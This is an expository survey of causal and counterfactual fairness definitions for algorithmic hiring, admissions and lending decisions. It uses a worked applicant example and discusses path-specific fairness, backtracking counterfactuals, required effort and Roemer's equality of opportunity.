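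In Ana's case, the only path from group membership to the offer is A → R → Q → offer. The employer's rule therefore shows unresolved discrimination unless someone declares Q resolving. That declaration makes the rule pass without changing any score, offer or equation. The definition doesn't require the declaration to be justified, so an employer could declare Q resolving even if access to resources only provided coaching in the tricks of the test. Kilbertus (2021) says explicitly in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that marking variables this way is a deliberate judgment call.

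Even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, data can't always show whether a predictor has unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal graphs can produce identical data, with the most accurate predictor showing unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

Whether a path is considered acceptable can depend on who has to justify it. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a skeptic, who objects to every path unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a benevolent observer, who accepts every path unless it runs through a *proxy*. A proxy is a variable, such as a person's name, that the protected attribute affects and that the analyst thinks should not influence the decision. The skeptic expects the employer to defend Q, while the benevolent observer accepts R unless someone objects to it.

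Suppose someone objects to R, and the employer has recorded R for each applicant. Kilbertus and colleagues propose setting the proxy, here R, to different values and choosing a rule whose results don't change. If the employer ranks applicants by Q + λR, the score equals T + (2 + λ)R, so access drops out when λ = −2. The employer would therefore rank by Q − 2R, which equals T.

That removes everything access contributed, including any real skill. *Path-specific fairness* lets us choose which influences to remove. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a college where race affects educational opportunities. These opportunities raise test scores both by preparing students better for college and directly, for instance through test preparation. The college might accept the influence that runs through preparedness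 and reject the direct influence. Path-specific fairness then requires an applicant's chance of admission to stay the same if we change race along the rejected path only.

We can do this for Ana at k = 1, where access adds one point of skill and one point of test technique. Let skill be S = T + R, so that Q = S + R and P = S. The employer accepts group influence on the score through skill but not through technique. If we change Ana's group only along the technique path, her S stays at 5 and she gains one point for technique, so her score becomes 6. This clears the bar, while her actual score of 5 did not, so the rule that uses Q fails. Ranking by Q − R cancels the extra point.

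| Rule | Influence of access that it lets through | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | All of it | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Q − R | The part that built skill | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Q − 2R | None | 5 | 3 | 5 |

An employer who wants the best performer should use the middle row, and someone who thinks nobody should gain from better access should use the last row. But using the middle row requires knowing k, which can't be worked out from scores alone.

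The employer also needs a record of R and can't substitute group membership for it. Suppose a few minority applicants had good access. Dana is one of them, with T = 3 and R = 1, and she scored 5. An employer who corrects scores by group would estimate her T as 5, the same as Ana's. An employer who has recorded R would correctly estimate it as 3.

### Whether race or sex can change on its own

These calculations assume *modularity*, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that we could alter without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that modularity fails for social categories such as sex and race.

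Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. Mass, the pope and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, even though a particular Catholic may never go to Mass. If every Catholic replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, a modular model would still treat "Catholic" as the same variable, with all its other effects intact, which is hard to believe. They call features such as Mass *constitutive*, meaning that these features make the category what it is and are not effects of it.

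They make the same argument about sex in admissions at Berkeley, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got in. The usual diagram has an arrow from sex to department choice, but they argue that part of what sex means in our society is the expectation that men do math and women do something else.

Their argument depends on what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but most of us would not consider that the same kind of wrong as rejecting women, because earlobes have no social meaning. They would acquire one if people with attached earlobes were steered away from math from childhood. So the things the diagram treats as effects of sex make sex discrimination a special kind of wrong. On this view, asking how Berkeley would treat women in a world where they applied to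 math as often as men is asking about a different category.

If belonging to Ana's minority likewise consists partly in having poor access, it is unclear whom we are imagining when we change her group. The problem seems worst for path-specific calculations, which must treat Ana as a majority applicant along one path and a minority applicant along another. The basic test at least changes her access along with her group, but it still treats group membership as a separate cause of her access.

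Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Experimenters, for example, change the race an employer perceives by putting different names on job applications.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that moving from race to perceived race only postpones the problem, because perceptions of race are closely linked to perceptions of names and schools. They also consider the reply that names and schools are merely signals of race. This reply avoids the objection completely only if every relevant social fact is treated as a signal. Race would then consist only of appearance and ancestry, which contradicts the social view of race that raised the problem.

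Mossé and colleagues' own solution uses two causal models at different levels of detail. In a detailed model of a bird trained to peck at anything red, crimson and scarlet objects make it peck and cyan ones do not. In a simpler model, red objects make it peck and blue ones do not. An object can't change from red to blue without also changing shade, so color and shade do not belong in one model as cause and effect. But each model works by itself, and a mapping that they call an *alignment* connects the two by assigning each shade to a color. The alignment is *causally consistent* if changing the shade and then translating the result into the simpler model gives the same result as translating first and then changing the color.

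On this account, race belongs in the simpler model, and names, schooling, appearance and family history belong in the detailed one. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these details that the alignment assigns the person to another race. The two levels can't vary independently, but they don't have to.

Many different changes to a résumé can count as changing the applicant's race, and their effects may differ. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" may affect callbacks differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. Perfect causal consistency would rule out such differences, but Mossé and colleagues expect real categories to be only approximately consistent. They accept that deciding how much inconsistency to tolerate, and which comparisons matter, is partly a moral question.

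The US Supreme Court faced a question of this kind in the case of a gay man fired for his sexual orientation. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom it would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues offer a good answer to the claim that causal models cannot represent a socially constructed category, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still seem right that someone has to say what the category consists of before the calculation can begin.

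### Is it just equal selection rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, accept the counterfactuals but doubt that they add much. *Demographic parity* requires a predictor's results to have the same distribution in every group, which in hiring means equal selection rates. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a counterfactually fair rule meets this requirement because it depends only on background factors and these have the same distribution in every group. In Ana's model, hiring on T selects equal shares of both groups if T has the same distribution in each.

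Silva agrees that this holds in the simplest setting. It can fail if a background factor is correlated with group membership, for example because something else influences both. It also does not carry over to path-specific fairness. The rule Q − R satisfies the employer who accepts influence through skill, but majority applicants still score a point higher on average and get more offers.

The main dispute is whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that any predictor with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. In their proof, they label the predictor's output the background factor and define a new predictor that returns it. Silva objects that labeling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anyone's score.

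Silva's counterexample uses bell-shaped score distributions, but a simpler one works the same way. Suppose half the minority applicants score 4 and half score 5, while half the majority applicants score 6 and half score 7. The employer hires the top half of each group, so selection rates are equal. If belonging to the majority adds two points to everyone's score, a minority applicant with a 5 would have scored 7 and been hired either way. But if minority applicants with a 4 would have scored 7 and those with a 5 would have scored 6, the data would be the same, yet the applicant with a 5 would not have been hired as a member of the majority. Even an experiment couldn't distinguish these cases, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

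Equal selection rates don't establish that a rule treats each person fairly, but they can reveal a bad causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter reran the law school analysis and compared the original methods with a simple alternative, which rescales the full model's predictions to give every group the same average and spread. The alternative had an error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge method and 0.908 for the remainder method.

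The remainder method was more accurate, but its predictions differed between groups by far more than chance would explain. The method assumes that the remainders are independent of race and sex, and if they had been, the predictions should not have differed this much. Kusner and colleagues had pointed out in their appendix that parity is a testable consequence of such assumptions. This result is evidence against that model of test scores, not against the definition of fairness. Silva similarly says that we learn little about counterfactual fairness from a predictor built on a wrong causal model.

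Rosenblatt and Witter also looked at 40 randomly chosen Black men in the data and found that the original methods ranked them in very different orders. They propose that a fair method should keep the original order within each group. Ranking by Q − 2A does that because it subtracts the same amount from everyone in a group. With several test scores, it is less clear which original order a method should keep.

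### Whether the constraint makes everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that adopts such a definition, with fewer educational opportunities in one racial group. They assumed that decision makers want more graduates and either want more diversity or don't mind it. For each causal definition of fairness they tried, they found another policy that would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. They prove that similar results hold for almost every possible population under most of these definitions.

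Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because the only policies that satisfied it admitted every applicant with the same probability, regardless of test score. Under any policy, some combination of race and score gives the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires applicants with that combination to have the same chance, on average, after a change of race. Their scores after the change could take any value, so the average can equal the highest chance only if applicants in the other group have that chance at every score. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

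This depends on a change of race having unpredictable effects on scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues note an exception when the change shifts every score by the same amount, as it does in Ana's model. There an employer can set a bar of 4 for the minority and 6 for the majority, which is equivalent to the rule T ≥ 4 and involves no lottery. If access improved only the score and not job performance, this rule also selects the best performers. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant shifts are rare in practice, and it does seem unlikely that good schooling would help every child equally.

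The theorem's claim that everyone loses also applies only to people who judge a policy by how many graduates and how much diversity it produces. It doesn't cover someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect a decision and who would accept fewer graduates to prevent that. That person would still have to explain why a lottery is better for the disadvantaged applicants it turns away.

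Silva separates predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness was designed for predictions, such as a student's likely grades. When a college decides whom to admit, it can combine these predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. But Silva takes seriously the worry that a fair prediction may not help the applicant. If access to resources built skill and the employer hires Ana over Cara, Ana will still find the job harder than Cara would have. Silva suggests that society could share the burden of failure, for example by funding loans to disadvantaged business owners or letting struggling students transfer easily to another program.

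### When nobody is sure of the graph

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations generally can't be fully verified, even with experiments on every variable. Suppose an analyst can't choose between two models that fit the employer's file equally well. In the first, access adds two points. In the second, it adds nothing, and majority applicants have a higher average T for some reason other than group membership.

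The rule Q − 2A is fair in the first model, but in the second it would take two points from Ana for belonging to the majority. The rule Q is fair only in the second model. To be fair in both, the employer would have to treat a minority applicant with a 5 the same as majority applicants with a 5 and with a 7. The same applies to any two scores two points apart, so a rule that never penalizes a higher score would have to ignore scores altogether.

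Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring only approximate fairness, but in all the competing models at once. Rosenblatt and Witter give the usual definition, which requires the prediction to change by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Ranking by Q − A meets it in both models with ε = 1. Ana's actual result is 5, and as a majority applicant she would get 6 in the first model and 4 in the second. But if the job requires at least 6, she is rejected, while in the first model she would be hired as a majority applicant.

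Analysts can also calculate the range of counterfactual results that the data and assumptions allow, which Silva recommends for further work. If the analyst knows only that access adds between zero and two points, Ana would have scored between 5 and 7 as a majority applicant. If the bar is 4, she gets the job at any score in that range. If the bar is 6, the result depends on which score is correct, and more data of the same kind won't narrow the range.

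The 2025 paper by Mossé and colleagues addresses uncertainty about what the group variable should include. They propose that the analyst write down an alignment and then test whether it is close to causally consistent. For Ana's employer, this could mean changing names, schools and other markers of group membership one at a time and comparing the effects on offers. If the effects differed greatly, a single arrow from group membership to the offer would be a poor summary of them.

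## Models that keep group membership fixed and vary opportunity

An analyst who doubts that it makes sense to imagine Ana in another group can keep her group fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for her to get the offer. Bynum and colleagues use this idea to build a family of fairness tests, which compare what people in different groups would need in order to get the job. The tests never override a causal equation, so they don't need modularity, the assumption at the center of the dispute over intervening on race. The analyst still has to decide whether a qualification measures merit or access to resources, and the result depends on that decision.

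### Weighing the possible explanations

Any of several changes to the background factors can often explain the same outcome, as with Ana's imagined score of 7. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore have the analyst supply a *backtracking conditional*, written P_B(U* | U), which assigns a weight to each alternative setting U* of the background factors, given their actual setting U. The calculation then has three steps.

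1. Find the pairs of actual and alternative backgrounds that fit both the person's record and the imagined outcome, and weight them.
2. Drop the actual backgrounds, which leaves a weighted set of alternatives.
3. Run each alternative through the unchanged equations and read off the result.

The weights can matter as much as the equations. In the earlier three-variable example, where the possible answers included 3, 3.5 and 4, two background factors can account for the change. If the conditional is a normal distribution centered on the actual values, the average answer is 3 + r/(1 + r), where r is the variance of the upstream factor divided by the variance of the other. Equal variances give 3.5, a much smaller upstream variance gives an answer close to 3, and a much larger one gives an answer close to 4.

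Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge than intervening. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking answers whenever the same background factors lead to the same values of every variable. If access built skill, P := T + 2R and P := Q are such a pair. They give different answers about whether a clerical error in Ana's score would change how well she works, but the same answer to every backtracking question. Backtracking is therefore better suited to explaining how an offer could have come about than to predicting what a coaching program would do. People seem to make a similar distinction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to reason backward when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly did not when asked about its effects.

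### What a person could change

Bynum and colleagues split the background factors into mutable ones, which the person could have changed, and immutable ones. Their "non-informative" conditional keeps each immutable factor at the person's actual value and draws each mutable factor from its distribution in the whole population. von Kügelgen and colleagues had described drawing every factor this way as an "extreme view", since what actually happened then has no bearing on what might have happened. Bynum and colleagues do it with the mutable factors because they want to establish first what changes are possible, and only afterwards how difficult they would be.

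The analyst next picks the opportunity set, S, from the variables that a person could change. For someone with record x, group a and decision y, the *counterfactual opportunity* to get decision y* is the distribution

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a).

The stars mark values in the alternative histories. The formula describes the opportunity variables of all the alternative versions of this person that get decision y*. A group's counterfactual opportunity is defined the same way, but for everyone in the group together. The person's actual value of S is their *realized opportunity*.

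Let Ana's group membership be immutable, which also fixes her access because R := A. Let T be mutable and make up the whole opportunity set. Suppose T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 7 in both groups, and the employer requires a score of 6. Ana gets the job in the versions where her T is 6 or 7, and Ben gets it in those where his T is 4, 5, 6 or 7.

*Equality of counterfactual opportunity* requires these distributions to match for every possible decision. The group-level version compares groups. The formal definition of the individual-level version compares one person with the whole population, though in their experiments Bynum and colleagues compare each person with the other group. The analyst can also restrict the comparison to people who got the same decision. The employer's rule fails the group-level version because minority applicants need at least a 6 and majority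 applicants only a 4.

### Hiring anyone who is qualified or in the majority

If X stands for an applicant's qualifications and ∨ means "or", the rule in Bynum and colleagues' running example is:

Ŷ = A ∨ (X > 0), with X drawn from a standard normal distribution in both groups.

The groups are equally qualified here, so any unfairness comes from the rule. A majority applicant gets an offer in every alternative, while a minority applicant gets one only in those where X is above 0. Because X follows a standard normal distribution, its average in those alternatives is √(2/π), or about 0.80.

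| | Average X among versions with an offer | Average X among versions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Majority | 0 | No such versions exist |

The first column shows that minority applicants need better qualifications. The empty cell is a technical problem because the definition requires a match for every decision, and here there is none. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that a backtracking question has no solution when the imagined event conflicts with the equations. But the lack of a solution also shows that, under this rule, a majority applicant would get the job however far their qualifications dropped.

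In larger models nobody can work out these distributions by hand, so Bynum and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their algorithm first infers the background factors of each of n applicants. It then makes n* passes through the file, each time drawing one alternative background per applicant, running it through the unchanged equations and storing the result next to the applicant's real record. Finally, the analyst keeps only the rows with the decision of interest. With 1,000 draws for one minority applicant, about 500 would have X above 0, and their average X would be close to 0.80. Bynum and colleagues call this a brute-force approach that does not scale. If offers are rare, the analyst discards most of the draws.

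### Required effort

*Required effort* is the distance between the opportunity variables a person has now and those of the versions of that person who get a different decision:

L(s, P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a)).

The analyst chooses the cost function L. If L is the average absolute distance, the required effort for a minority applicant at X = −1 is about 1.80, because the applicant is 1 point below the threshold and the versions of that applicant who get the job are on average 0.80 points above it.

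The number is larger than the 1 point the applicant needs because the formula measures the distance to a typical qualified person, not to the threshold. For an applicant at −0.1, who barely missed, it gives 0.90. The formula also makes sense only for a change of decision. A majority applicant at −1 already has an offer, but the formula still gives 1.17 with an offer as the target, because the fresh draws scatter people who had no need to move. To compare the two applicants at −1, we have to set the majority applicant's value to zero by hand.

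Group effort compares the opportunity variables of everyone in a group who got one decision with those of counterfactual versions of the same people who got the other decision. Rejected minority applicants have an average X of −0.80 and their successful versions average 0.80, a difference of 1.60. The majority has no rejected applicants, so this comparison cannot be made for it.

These models compare actual people across groups. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) keeps the older approach and compares each rejected applicant's effort with that of a hypothetical twin with a different protected attribute.

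### Two simulated applicant pools

Bynum and colleagues also tried their tests on a more complicated example, with two simulated pools of job applicants in which age is the protected attribute. In the table, A is the age group, C stands for age-related circumstances that nobody can change, and M for other factors that people can change. N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b.

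| Variable | Balanced pool | Unbalanced pool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| C | N(A/2, 1) | N(A/2, 1) |
| M | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| First qualification, X₁ | N(M, 1) | N(2C + M, 1) |
| Second qualification, X₂ | N(3M, 1) | N(3M, 1) |
| Job success, Y | N(X₁ + X₂ + 2C + M − 1, 1) | N(X₁ + X₂ + 2C + M − 2, 1) |

The important change is that the first qualification, X₁, depends on circumstances in the unbalanced pool, for instance because one age group had less access to training. X₁ averages 1 point higher in group 1 there, and this is a skill difference because X₁ contributes to job success. Circumstances also affect success directly, so group 1 does the job better by 1 point on average even in the balanced pool. In the unbalanced pool the gap is 2 points.

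Bynum and colleagues generated datasets of 500 applicants and fitted several linear regressions to predict success, each using a different subset of the variables and none using age. They treated a prediction above 0 as a favorable decision. The opportunity set contained both qualifications and M. They measured how far each applicant's counterfactual opportunity was from the other age group's, using a distance that is zero when two distributions match.

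In the balanced pool, every model that ignored C passed. In the unbalanced pool, no model passed, and Bynum and colleagues point out that even a random predictor would fail. When they dropped X₁ from the opportunity set, a model could pass again if it used neither C nor X₁.

Required effort varied a lot between applicants. Individuals generally needed more effort to change their outcomes in the unbalanced pool, but group effort was often higher in the balanced pool. One possible reason is that group effort compares two distributions without tracking who moved. If one applicant has to go from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, each moves a full point but the group's distribution doesn't change. Changing an outcome was typically harder for group 0 in both pools.

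Some of what these calculations count as effort is movement from a favorable decision to an unfavorable one, which nobody is trying to make. Bynum and colleagues say that an analyst can choose a cost function that counts only moves toward a favorable decision.

### The law school data again

Bynum and colleagues then returned to the law school survey that Kusner and colleagues had used. They took a random sample of 5,000 students and reduced race to majority or minority and first-year grades to high or low. They kept the model behind Fair Add, the predictor that uses only the remainders of the GPA and the LSAT, and compared a predictor of this kind with full, unaware and random predictors.

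| Opportunity set | Predictors that passed |
|---|---|
| The two remainders | Random and Fair Add |
| The two remainders and the LSAT score | None |

With only the remainders in the opportunity set, Fair Add passes the backtracking test, as it does the interventional one. A predictor that uses raw scores fails because a minority student would need a larger remainder to get the same prediction. When the LSAT score itself is added to the set, Fair Add fails too. The data and predictors are the same in both versions of the backtracking test, so the change in result comes entirely from the analyst's decision about whether an unequal distribution of LSAT scores is acceptable.

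### Why a random rule can fail

The example of Ana's employer shows how a lottery can be called unfair because applicants have unequal test scores, odd as that seems. When T runs from 1 to 7 in both groups, minority scores run from 1 to 7 and majority scores from 3 to 9. Each cell below gives the average among versions who get the job, with the minority first.

| Rule | Opportunity set is T | Opportunity set is the score Q |
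|---|---|---|
| Hire if Q is at least 6 | 6.5 and 5.5, fails | 6.5 and 7.5, fails |
| Hire if T is at least 4 | 5.5 and 5.5, passes | 5.5 and 7.5, fails |
| Hire at random | 4 and 4, passes | 4 and 6, fails |

When T is the opportunity set, the test detects whether the rule requires more of one group than the other. When Q is the opportunity set, the lottery fails because the two groups' scores are as unequal among the people it picks as among all applicants. Any other rule that sometimes hires and sometimes rejects people from each group would also fail, because some minority applicants score 1 and no majority applicant does. Whatever decision those applicants get, the minority's score distribution for that decision will contain a 1 and the majority's will not.

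With Q in the set, the test result therefore depends on both the employer's rule and the history of the applicant pool. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in this sense requires changing whatever process made the qualifications unequal. That seems right, but it also means that a failure by itself is no evidence against the employer. An employer who hires by lottery, one who corrects for access and one who ignores it would all fail, and the third differs from the other two only in the first column. Someone who wants to judge schools and employers separately needs both columns.

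von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example of changing society and leaving the rule alone. A bank approves a credit card for anyone whose income is above a cutoff. Half of each group qualifies, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out, so its rejected members are on average 1.60 below the cutoff, against 0.80 in the other group. To equalize those distances perfectly by changing the rule, the bank would have to approve everyone or no one. von Kügelgen and colleagues instead simulate a subsidy of 1.5 for everyone in the first group who is more than 1.5 below the cutoff. Their equations imply that this cuts the average distance to about 0.92 without changing a single approval. The subsidy also costs money that the bank doesn't have to pay, so somebody still has to decide who should.

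The individual test compares one person, whose circumstances are fixed, with a group of people whose circumstances differ. In the simulation's unbalanced pool, X₁ has a variance of 2 across the alternative versions of one person and 6 across the other age group, so the distributions can't match, whichever group the person belongs to. A random rule would fail the individual test even if circumstances had nothing to do with age, as long as they affected X₁, but it would then pass the group test. The failure in the simulation therefore reflects unequal circumstances within each age group as well as between them, and the equations imply that the differences within groups are larger.

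The opposite problem is that some very unequal rules satisfy the definition. Suppose 60 percent of majority applicants and 30 percent of minority applicants have a degree, and an employer hires exactly those who do. In both groups, everyone hired has a degree and everyone rejected lacks one. If having a degree is the whole opportunity set, the distributions match for both decisions, so the rule satisfies equality of counterfactual opportunity, although majority applicants get offers at twice the rate. The definition compares people who received the same decision and leaves out how likely each group was to receive it. An analyst could calculate that likelihood from the same samples. In Ana's example, 2 of the 7 possible values of T lead to an offer for a minority applicant and 4 of the 7 for a majority applicant.

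### Where the moral judgment enters

The definitions use the predictor Ŷ, the opportunity set and the background factors, but not job performance. They therefore give the same result for a given rule whether access built skill or only improved the score. An analyst who thinks this difference matters has to represent it through the opportunity set, which is harder than it seems.

Bynum and colleagues suggest leaving a qualification out of the set if its unequal distribution is morally acceptable. The employer may still be unable to use that qualification freely, as it could if it declared the variable resolving in the framework of Kilbertus and colleagues. In the unbalanced pool, the models that pass once X₁ is out of the set don't use X₁, because a model that did would let circumstances change how much of X₂ and M a person needs. For Ana's employer, likewise, the rule based on Q fails whether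 or not Q is in the set.

A defender of formal equality, who thinks Q measures merit and that its origin is irrelevant, could make that rule pass by recording only whether an applicant reached 6. The opportunity set would then contain a yes or a no, as in the degree example. It would be strange if keeping less detailed records made the rule fairer.

The division into mutable and immutable factors is also partly a moral choice. In the case where Ana's 5 points are 4 of talent and 1 of practice, and Ben's 3 points are 1 of talent and 2 of practice, a luck egalitarian would hold talent fixed. Both then need one more unit of practice to reach the bar, since Ben's access gives him two more points. The minimum effort is equal if it is measured by the absolute increase in practice, but greater for Ana if it is measured by the proportional increase, because she has to double her practice while Ben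 has to increase his by half.

If the analyst lets talent vary too, some versions of Ana get the job with no more practice than she has now. Treating access as mutable would require changing the model, because R := A leaves no background factor that could give Ana good access while keeping her in the minority. The analyst would have to add one, and would then be assuming that Ana could have obtained good access, which may or may not be true.

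Bynum and colleagues are open about most of this. They say that the opportunity set contains what "we believe" captures opportunity, and that the cost function represents choices specific to the problem. *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness*, a workshop precursor, bases its definition on whether changing the outcome would place "an undue burden" on the person, and the definition is meant to be compatible with different views of what counts as an undue burden. The framework shows what follows from each view, but a passing result is not evidence that the view behind it is correct.

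### Refinements from 2026

Later work has done more to replace the fresh draw from the population than any other assumption. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) prefer the smallest change to the background factors that would produce the imagined outcome. For the minority applicant at −1, this means moving just past the threshold. Bynum and colleagues, in their own illustration of the hiring rule, draw alternatives from a normal distribution centered on the applicant. The required effort, measured as absolute distance, depends heavily on which method we use.

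| Choice of alternatives | Applicant at X = −1 | Applicant at X = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws from the population | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Draws centered on the applicant | 1.53 | 0.86 |
| Smallest sufficient change | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The last row is closest to what an applicant would mean by effort. In that row, the second applicant is ten times closer to an offer than the first applicant, compared with twice as close in the first row.

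Liu and colleagues also show that the older method is sensitive to the spread of the conditional distribution. In two small examples, they concentrated a normal conditional distribution more tightly around the actual background while keeping the facts and the question the same. The average distance moved fell from 2.57 to 0.15 in one example and from 2.21 to 0.07 in the other.

Liu and colleagues mainly address the case in which a record fits more than one background. Suppose Ana's score includes some luck on the day of the test, E, so that Q = T + 2R + E. A score of 5 could then mean a T of 5 and no luck, or a T of 4 and one point of luck. Liu and colleagues keep all such possibilities, weight them by their probability, and move each one to the nearest background that would produce the imagined outcome. They measure distance by adding up squared changes, so the smallest change that raises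 Ana's score by one point is half a point of T and half a point of luck. The skill she needs to gain drops to half a point because the method attributes the other half to better luck. They also offer a version in which the background factors must remain independent of each other. In one of their examples, this condition reduces two equally likely answers to one.

de Aguas and Jullum have a direct way to prevent luck from doing part of the work. The analyst names the background factors that may change, which they call the scope, and all the others keep their actual values. With E outside the scope, Ana needs the full point of T. Bynum and colleagues had already held immutable factors fixed, and their method amounts to a scope of mutable factors combined with fresh draws. de Aguas and Jullum treat these as two separate decisions. The scope determines which explanations are possible at all,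 and the weights determine which of the possible ones are plausible. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) arrives at a similar result from a more abstract definition of causation, in which fixing more or fewer variables rules backtracking out or lets it in.

They tested this on 200 people from the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model had predicted a lower income for all 200. They varied how closely each alternative background had to resemble the actual one. The table gives the average probability that a person's alternative gets the favorable prediction.

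| Factors that may change | Fresh draws | Draws close to the actual background |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| Education, type of employer, hours and occupation | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| All background factors | 0.089 | 0.051 |

This is the probability that equality of counterfactual opportunity leaves out. Fresh draws are the most generous setting, and they more than double the estimated chance under the "education only" scope. Other things about the person can still change under this scope, because the model's equations carry the effects of schooling forward. With fresh draws, working hours rose with a probability of 0.77 in the successful alternatives, and occupation changed with a probability of 0.63.

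de Aguas and Jullum warn against reading such results as advice. An explanation of how a different decision could have come about becomes a recommendation only if the person can actually change the variables involved and if changing them would work. Telling Ana that people like her get the job when their T is 6 or 7 does not give her a way to raise it.

They also measured how much data contribute to their estimate of how often, among people with an unfavorable prediction whose alternatives succeed, the successful alternative has at least a bachelor's degree. When they dropped the assumed link between actual and alternative backgrounds and kept only the separate totals for each, those totals were compatible with any value from 0 to 1 in 16 of 18 set-ups. Adding the share of people who had both an unfavorable prediction and a successful alternative narrowed the range of possible values to a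 median width of 0.12. But that share came from their fitted model and the weights they had chosen, and no record of real applicants could have supplied it.

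## Other ways to measure effort under unequal circumstances

An employer can't use required effort in the backtracking models to tell how hard Ana has already tried, or whether she tried harder than Ben. The economist John Roemer proposed a way to measure this in 1993, and computer scientists have since developed others. These methods give different answers about Ana and Ben, mainly because "effort" means different things in them.

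### Comparing people only with others in the same circumstances

In *Equality of opportunity: A progress report*, Roemer (2002) divides the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, effort and policy. People with the same circumstances form a *type*. The luck egalitarian aim is to let outcomes vary with effort but not with circumstances.

Roemer measures effort by how a person's absolute effort, such as years in school, ranks within their type. Two people who hold the same rank in their types count as having tried equally hard, even if their absolute effort differs. He doesn't compare absolute effort directly because circumstances affect it. Suppose poor children leave school earlier on average. If they aren't responsible for their families, they aren't responsible for belonging to a type in which most people leave early.

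Suppose, as before, that T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 7 and that access adds two points to the score. The types are people with poor access and people with good access.

| | Type | Score | Scores in the type | Rank from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Poor access | 5 | 1 to 7 | 5th of 7 |
| Ben | Good access | 5 | 3 to 9 | 3rd of 7 |
| Cara | Good access | 7 | 3 to 9 | 5th of 7 |

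Ana and Ben have equal scores, but Ana ranks higher and ties with Cara. This is the same order as ranking them by T, and the employer doesn't need to know how much access adds. The ranks would be the same whether access added ten points or helped strong applicants more than weak ones, as long as nobody changed places within a type.

The ranks would also be the same if access added nothing and people in Ben's type had a T two points higher on average. Roemer would still call Ana's effort greater, because he thinks the distribution of effort in a type is a fact about the type and not about anyone in it. Someone who thinks Ben's type earned its higher average would disagree. Comparing ranks across types therefore requires a moral assumption, roughly that the types are equally deserving.

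Roemer designed the method for choosing policies, such as how to divide a school budget. Let v_t(π, φ) be the outcome under policy φ for a person of type t at rank π, where π runs from 0 to 1. The best policy is the φ that maximizes

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(π, φ) dπ.

At each rank, we find the type that does worst. We then average these worst outcomes over all ranks and pick the policy with the highest average. We use the worst outcome at each rank instead of requiring equality between types because strict equality might require making everyone worse off. We average over ranks because the best policy for one rank is usually not the best for another. A utilitarian would average everyone's outcomes, and a planner who follows Rawls would look only at the worst-off person. Roemer's formula falls between the two because it gives priority to people who do badly because of their type, but not to people who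 do badly because of low effort.

The formula needs only records of outcomes by type, not observations of effort. Roemer assumes that effort explains all the variation within a type and that more effort always brings a better outcome, so a person's rank by outcome within their type is also their rank by effort. He admits that this counts luck as effort.

Roemer and the labor economist Julian Betts applied the method to school funding and the later wages of young American men. Jenkins reports in *Effort as Responsibility* that a student whose better-educated parent had less than eight years of schooling would get $5,360 in school funding, in 1989 dollars, while one with a parent who had been to college would get $1,110.

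### Ranks in machine learning

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies Roemer's idea to predictive models. The model replaces the policy, and features people are not accountable for replace circumstances. A person's effort is defined as the benefit they should get based only on the features they are accountable for. An example is the salary their education and experience would justify. The model inevitably gives some people more than this and others less. Fairness requires people with equal effort to have the same chance of such gains and losses.

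In their hiring example, years of education represent effort and sex is the circumstance. Two women have 5 and 3 years of education, and two men have 7 and 5. If absolute effort matters, the woman and the man with 5 years should have the same prospects. If rank within each sex matters, the woman with 5 years should have the same prospects as the man with 7. The man with 5 years may then end up in a worse job than the woman with 5.

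Heidari and colleagues also use the framework to show the assumptions behind common fairness tests. Demographic parity follows from assuming that everyone deserves the same, and equal error rates across groups follow from assuming that people deserve their recorded outcomes. If access built skill and the recorded outcome is job performance, the second assumption implies that Cara deserves her two extra points.

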